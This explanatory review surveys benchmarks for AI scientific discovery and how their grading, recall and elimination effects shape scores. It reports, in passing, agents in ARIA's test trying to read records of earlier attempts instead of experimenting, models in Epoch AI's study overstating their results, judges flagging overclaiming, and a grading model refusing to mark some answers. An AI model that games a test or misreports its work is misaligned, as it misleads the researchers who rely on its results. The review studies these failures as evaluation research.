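A judge model rated open answers from 1 to 5 by breaking the published finding into individual facts and checking whether the answer included each one. The table shows the results for seven models in the Biomni scaffold.

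| Model | Open questions (1 to 5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.58 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 1.85 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.53 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% |

Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 were in the same order on the multiple-choice and open questions and six were in the opposite order, with one tie. Qwen3-32B came within four points of Claude in multiple choice but had the lowest rating on the open questions. GPT-4o was last in multiple choice but beat three models on the open ones.

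Some of this disagreement is due to chance. With 50 questions, the standard error on a score of 44% is seven points, so the multiple-choice questions do not reliably distinguish the five models that scored between 40% and 46%. Claude scored well ahead on the open-answer questions.

The table doesn't show how many points the answer options added, because a rating that starts at 1 and gives partial credit is not comparable with a percentage, and the paired questions often ask about different aspects of a finding. The team did find some direct evidence of elimination when they read the agents' work. In some cases, an agent had used known literature to rule out options instead of analysing the data.

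### Questions inside research projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, kept the questions short but tied them to research projects. Experts chose projects of real interest and split each into scenarios, steps that recur in many projects. For a project on new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin, the scenarios include predicting a reaction's product and working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. Their benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, has 1,125 multiple-choice and short-answer questions in 43 scenarios.

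The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but only 60% to 75% on the new benchmark, depending on the field. Scores varied much more between scenarios, with GPT-5 getting 85% on planning how to make a molecule and 23% on working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. A chemist who needed help with spectra would not see this difference in a single chemistry score.

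Song and colleagues then tested models on eight whole projects. In each round, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program scored them. The most promising candidates went into the next round.

Models often succeeded on projects in the fields where they answered questions well. The best models did well on both questions and projects in gene editing, protein design, improving organic molecules and finding equations that fit data. They did badly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most of them also failed to beat a standard search algorithm on a related physics project.

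Two projects were exceptions to this pattern. Models did poorly on questions about transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed at most 100 proposals to find, among 1.37 million candidates, the complex whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field.

The opposite happened in retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the steps that would make it. Models did well on the questions, but their full routes often contained invalid molecules or reactions, and they did no better than traditional software. GPT-4o produced the best routes, although The Decoder reports that it averaged 49% on the questions, compared with 66% for GPT-5.

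Song and colleagues conclude that finding a promising direction can matter more than precise knowledge. For the metal complexes, feedback alone may explain the result, since a model that is told how good each proposal was can improve without being able to predict the answer. The evidence that models lacked the relevant knowledge is also weak, because the two scenarios on metal complexes and related chemical properties contain only 18 questions in total.

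The retrosynthesis result is harder to explain away. Ríos-García and colleagues found that short questions could rank three models in the same order as full tasks, but this probably works only if the questions cover the steps at which models fail. A model may be good at choosing one reaction and still write an impossible molecule several steps into a route. The study covered eight projects, a few models and one search strategy, so it can show that such mismatches happen but not how common they are.

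*BixBench3* (2026), a successor to BixBench, gives an agent a research objective, the raw data from a published biology study and guidance on the methods. The agent has to carry out the whole computational analysis rather than answer short questions of this kind. Because the guidance describes the methods, the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can complete a long analysis, not whether it can decide which analysis to do.

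### Grading open work

The simplest way to grade an open answer is to compare it with a **reference answer**. For LABBench2's literature, figure, protocol and database questions, a second model makes the comparison, as in answer matching. The grade depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets full marks even if the agent guessed or remembered it.

A reference answer can also be too narrow. In one new LABBench2 task, the model is told that experts excluded a study from a systematic review, and it has to give their reason. A study can have several serious faults, and a model may get no credit for naming a real one that the experts didn't mention. In other problems, the data may support more than one answer. After outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 genetics problems in *GeneBench Pro*, its makers redesigned those with this weakness.

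Even the comparison can fail. In the June 2026 run of LABBench2, the grading model refused to mark nine of the 168 literature answers.

A **rubric** lists what a good answer should contain, and the grader gives credit for each item the answer includes. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, introduced 750 tasks written by experts, with about 25 criteria per task. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* explains that an answer can reach the right general conclusion and still be incomplete, for instance by overlooking an important limitation of an experiment. A rubric can therefore give credit for calculations and justifications as well as conclusions. But an approach the rubric's writers didn't anticipate may get little credit, and the score depends on how strictly the grader applies the criteria.

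Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *K-Bench* how much scores can depend on the grader. They gave nine models 178 real requests from users of K-Dense, their company's research agent. Three judge models read each run, opened the files it produced and scored it out of ten. A score of 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits.

The judges broadly agreed on the order of the models, but not on how good the work was. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined average, although two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 higher. Without a human baseline, there is no way to tell which judge's standard was closest to a scientist's.

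Rubrics can also reward good writing. All nine models scored lower for scientific accuracy (6.22 on average) than for communication (7.33). The judges flagged overclaiming in 31.4% of the assessments, and 47.9% of the runs ended without producing a file. A grader who read only the final message could miss some of these failures.

Comparisons with human graders are encouraging but limited. For *HeurekaBench*, 11 experts graded 25 answers, and the judge model came within one point of their most common rating on 23 of them. However, one point is a large margin when the best and worst models in the table are only 1.11 points apart.

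*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models to grade answers to open questions about laboratory photographs and measurements, with a separate rubric for each question. On a sample of answers from Claude Opus 4.7, the judges' average for each category was within 1.4 percentage points of the experts' average. Close averages are only weak evidence that the individual marks were right.

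An **executable check** runs a program on the agent's work. In one SeqQA2 task, the agent designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where a copying reaction should begin and end. Many different primers would work, so the check simulates the reaction with the proposed primers instead of comparing them to a single reference answer.

A programmatic check can accept a correct solution that nobody had thought of, and its result doesn't depend on how well the answer is written. But it covers only what its programmers specified. A cloning design that passes a simulation could still fail in a laboratory, and a model could pass by reproducing a known design from memory. Many scientific tasks, such as judging whether a study is trustworthy, have no such program.

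For the enzyme question, the reference answer would be "adding a disulfide bridge". A rubric could also give credit for reading the activity at both temperatures and dividing one by the other. An executable check could run the agent's script on a new table of activity figures, which would expose a script that only printed a remembered answer. Passing this check would show only that the script used the data, because the agent might have decided on its answer before writing the script.

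### Recall without options

Removing the options stops a model from eliminating wrong answers, but the model can still answer from memory. When the *HeurekaBench* team asked Claude 4 Sonnet the open questions directly, without a scaffold to analyse the data, its average rating was 1.90. Five of the seven models in the table scored lower, even with the scaffold and the data. This happened although the rubric told the judge to give full credit for a fact only if the answer tied it to specific results from the dataset, and the team had removed questions that both Claude and GPT-4o answered well from general knowledge.

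Li and colleagues found something similar when they gave eight models the wrong images for 100 open questions. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models did use the images. But they kept about half of their score, presumably because a description of the experiment and some general chemistry were enough for partial credit. With the right images, undergraduates averaged 31.0% and PhD participants 45.9%.

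Laurent and colleagues based LABBench2's database questions on obscure entries from 43 data sources, partly to stop models from answering with knowledge from training. GPT-5.2 scored only 7.0% on these questions without tools, while the best model on the leaderboard reached 45.3%. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized the answers. But an agent that finds the right database entry may only have to copy it out, so questions that can't be answered from memory may still require little derivation.

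## Discovery tasks whose answers cannot be recalled

An obscure database entry is hard to remember, but it has been written down, so it may be in a model's training data. Other tests ask for answers that nobody had published when developers trained the model. Abram explains that such tests are hard to build because an agent can look up the answer to a solved problem, while an unsolved problem has no known answer for a grader to compare with. Abram suggests using problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

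### Worlds with invented laws

Programmers can give a simulation any laws they choose, and they know what those laws are. DiscoveryWorld (Jansen and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 120 scientific tasks in a text-based simulator, with separate marks for completing a task and for explaining the discovery behind it. An agent that stumbles on a working solution can therefore earn the mark for completion without earning the one for explanation.

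NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues (2026), starts from real laws of physics and alters them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity, where

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² becomes *F* = *G*′*m*₁*m*₂/*r*<sup>1.5</sup>

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to 25% in our world and to about 35% in the altered one. An agent can work out the altered exponent by measuring the force at both distances, because log(1/0.35)/log 2 is about 1.5. If it answers with the textbook law instead, it will be wrong. The alterations keep the units consistent (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026), so checking the units won't reveal the change.

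The benchmark has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. They combine three levels of difficulty for the equation, three versions of each law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a judge model decides whether the submitted equation is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants, and a second measure compares the two equations' predictions on 5,000 new inputs. The measures are separate because a wrong equation can still predict well over a limited range.

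According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and very slight measurement noise halved their performance. Those models predate April 2026, when Zheng and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference, so current ones may do better.

Altering a law stops an agent from recalling the full answer, but the agent can still recall most of it. In the gravity example, an agent that knows the real law can assume that the force depends on both masses and on some power of the distance, so it has little left to find except the exponent. The agent also knows from the start which quantities matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, although identifying them can be most of the work in real research.

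### From first observation to submitted theory

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, built simulated worlds that are less like ours. Its staff often heard the argument that language models can only produce simple variations on rules they have already seen. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tests this argument with five worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules, which ARIA keeps secret so they don't end up in training data.

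Their agent, Albert, uses one language model in several roles. It investigates a world as follows:

1. The Explorer tries out the world's instruments, of which there are three to six, and records what happens.
2. The Theorist reads these records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment to test each.
3. The Director chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next.
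4. The Technician runs the chosen experiment, under instructions not to change the plan.
5. The Theorist reads the new results, and the cycle repeats. When the records become too long for the model to read, a Chronicler condenses them.
6. The Director submits a theory when it judges the theory complete, or after 24 hours.

Gemini and GPT models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory states correctly. People checked many of these counts. The table gives Rowstron and Chadha's results for two of the newest models they tested.

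| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

If the cause-and-effect world also has five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. Neither model could have looked up the rules it found, and finding all five chemistry rules by luck is very unlikely. These results are much stronger evidence that a model worked out its answers than a correct letter on a multiple-choice test would be.

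The scoring is generous, however. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a world on one attempt has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three. The graders also did not penalize false rules. An agent that found three rules and invented two would score the same as one that found three and invented none, although a scientist would much prefer the second.

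*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room with ordinary physics that contains three balls and a decorative grey tile. Fourteen other rooms each change one physical law. An agent that reports a strange force in the ordinary room, or says the tile affects the balls' motion, has invented a rule that the evidence doesn't support.

Even secret rules can leak. In early runs of ARIA's test, some agents found the records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run. They also worry that if language models help design the worlds, the hidden rules may be easy for language models to guess.

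### Predicting a world and explaining it

DiscoverPhysics shows in more detail where agents fail. In its 22 worlds, moving particles obey unfamiliar laws. Some worlds have forces that change over time, for example, and others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. The agent is told at the start that the laws may differ from ours, and it receives the paths of a few particles.

In each round, the agent can release test particles, choosing their positions, velocities and charges, and when to measure them. The simulator returns their movements with some random error. The agent can also propose a law and use a program to fit the law's constants to the data so far. When its rounds run out, it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. One submitted law described a pull towards another particle that weakened in proportion to distance and depended partly on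 velocity.

To pass, the program must predict the paths of new particles well enough, and the explanation must score at least 90% on a rubric written by people. Wiemann and colleagues describe the limit for predictions as a 10% error, but this is the squared error divided by the variance of the paths, so a typical error in position can be as large as √0.1, or 32%, of the standard deviation. Because this limit is loose, the explanation is an important part of the test.

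The best of the eleven models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed when something was hidden. For example, if a test particle curves towards a point where nothing is visible, an agent can add terms to its equation until the curve fits, or it can check whether an unseen particle is there. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less than others from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it fitted the data without revising its explanation of the world.

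In another version of the task, the computer chose the starting positions at random. Open-source models did about as well then as when they designed their own experiments, which suggests that they weren't choosing informative ones. A multiple-choice question can't test how well a model chooses experiments, because the question writer has already decided which evidence matters.

### Experimental results newer than the model

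*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) takes its 405 questions from real experiments first published after 31 March 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome. Half the questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. The models could not search the web, so the benchmark tests language models rather than scientific agents.

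| Format | Share of questions | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | How do two species of capuchin monkey compare in social tolerance and problem-solving? | Generally highest |
| Free response | 32% | What happens to the temperature and flow of a beam of cold atoms when the trapping lasers are stronger? | Lower |
| Numerical value | 28% | How many decibels does a light modulator drift in 16 minutes? | Generally lowest |

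The three groups contain different questions, so the order could simply reflect their difficulty. To check, Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-response ones, and accuracy fell for nearly every model. As in earlier experiments, part of the fall occurred because models could no longer pick the right option by chance.

The low scores on numerical questions also depend on how much error the markers allow. The accepted range for the modulator is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, which is 10% either side of the midpoint. For a question about how quickly a light-sensitive electrode responds, the accepted answer is 0.0022 seconds, give or take 0.002, so a prediction almost twice the measured value would still count as correct.

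Scores were low overall. The next table shows accuracy on all 405 questions, with and without background facts that experts had selected.

| Test-taker | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| Human experts | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% | 15.8% |

Someone who guessed among four options on every multiple-choice question and got everything else wrong would score about 10% overall, so most of Llama's score could come from guesses. Gemini's five-point lead over the experts is less than two standard errors, which makes it weak evidence that the model predicts experiments better than people do.

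Basing questions on new results doesn't prevent elimination either. In the capuchin question, two of the four options say that white-faced capuchins are the more tolerant species. According to the background facts, brown capuchins and their relatives are notably tolerant of one another. A reader can therefore reject both options and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the remaining two.

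They also don't entirely rule out recall, as Jung and colleagues' medical reviews showed. One SciPredict question was about a ratio that describes how the number of protons varies in collisions between gold nuclei. A human expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and cited a 2021 paper that reported that value from an earlier phase of the same experiment. A model could have used the earlier result in the same way.

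The most useful result is that experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Experts rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But when Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by the experts' ratings, the models also did better on the more feasible ones.

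This pattern could appear if models got some answers by reasoning from known principles, but also if those questions were closer to familiar findings. In both cases, a scientist can't tell from a model's stated confidence which predictions to trust. The 80% figure can apply to at most a quarter of the questions, because experts got only 20% right overall.

Such a benchmark is useful for only a limited time, because models trained on newer text may have learnt the results from the papers and could recall them even without web access. Replacing the questions is expensive. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Newer papers may also differ in topic, quality or difficulty, as Abram warns, so a change in scores between two editions of the benchmark might not reflect a change in the models.

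### Methods withheld from the model

Another approach is to ask an agent to match a recent advance that it has never read about. Epoch AI (2026) did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a new method for training AI models. The agents had to find a method that worked as well, but it didn't have to be the same one. Their score was their improvement as a percentage of the human method's. For example, if the human method raised a result by 20 points, an agent that raised it by three would score 15%.

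GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models' reports overstated the results, but this did not affect the scores because Epoch AI measured the improvement directly.

Two newer models already knew about the human method and did better, but neither fully solved the task, which shows that knowing about a method does not guarantee being able to make it work. The improvement may not be due to recall alone, because the newer models may also be more capable in other ways. A better comparison would test the same model with and without a description of the method.

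The study covers one method and very few models, so the 15% and 2% figures don't estimate how well agents do AI research in general. The study is also hard to repeat. Once a method is public, newer models' training data is likely to include it, and researchers need another advance of similar difficulty to test them.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a more extreme version. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test would be whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence of reasoning, because nobody had yet written the theory down.

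The main difficulty would be keeping later knowledge out. A modern edition of an old paper might include a footnote that mentions Einstein's result, and the people running the test could give hints unintentionally. Far less text exists from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, so the system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. And with a single theory to find, the result would be weak evidence of how often the system could make other discoveries.

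### Open problems in mathematics

Evaluators don't have to withhold the answer to an open problem, because nobody knows it. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large sets of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side.

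An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model had no answer key to recall and no options to rule out. It may well have used techniques from published work, as mathematicians do, but combining known techniques into a new proof is derivation in the sense used here. The result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read.

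A successful proof is weak evidence of how often a model will succeed, because successes attract attention while failed attempts usually go unreported. If a company tried its model on 500 open problems and the model solved 1% of them, the company would have five discoveries to announce. Estimating reliability would require a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of every attempt.

The proof also doesn't show how the model would handle experimental evidence. A reader can check each step of a proof without collecting data. Abram similarly distinguishes physics from formal mathematics, where a computer can verify every inference. A system that excels at proofs may still choose the wrong physical model or misread the significance of a numerical result.

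An experimenter also has to decide whether a surprising measurement is a discovery, noise or a mislabelled sample, and can't do so by logic alone. Zhang and Li's agents could analyse gene data correctly, but often kept a familiar answer that the data contradicted. A model that is very good at proofs could still make this mistake.

### From simulations to real laboratories

Simulated worlds test the use of evidence more directly, but they leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. The worlds in Rowstron and Chadha's test are fully observable, and several give the same result whenever the agent repeats an action. Their instruments are software and never need calibrating. The simulated laboratories of Ríos-García and colleagues have some of the same limits. Rowstron and Chadha say that their results concern scientific search under controlled rules, not discovery in the real world.

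NewtonBench scores fell when noise was added, which suggests that these simplifications matter. Noise can make a wrong theory look right, so an agent has to decide when to repeat an experiment. ARIA's other test, in which Albert adjusts 40 ingredients to make the best material, includes this problem and also penalizes experiments after the first 15. When the agents could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. In a laboratory where each experiment takes a week, GPT-5.4 might be more useful.

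Tasks with invented laws can also penalise an agent for distrusting surprising data, even though such distrust is often reasonable in real science. An agent that blames the equipment will waste experiments or give the wrong answer. A low score may therefore mean that the agent trusts established physics more than the invented world warrants, not that it can't infer a law from data. Telling agents in advance that the laws may differ, as DiscoverPhysics does, reduces this problem.

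Small samples add to the uncertainty, since ARIA has five worlds and DiscoverPhysics has 22. If an agent passes half of 22 worlds, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The designers also did not choose the worlds at random, which adds uncertainty that this figure leaves out.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* includes tasks with real scientific data to better resemble real research. A model must find a formula that respects physical constraints and predicts unseen observations better than the published one, so recalling the published formula is not enough. The models sometimes succeeded, but they did not reliably choose the best of the formulas they had produced. A scientist who asked for a single answer could therefore receive a worse formula than one the model had already found.
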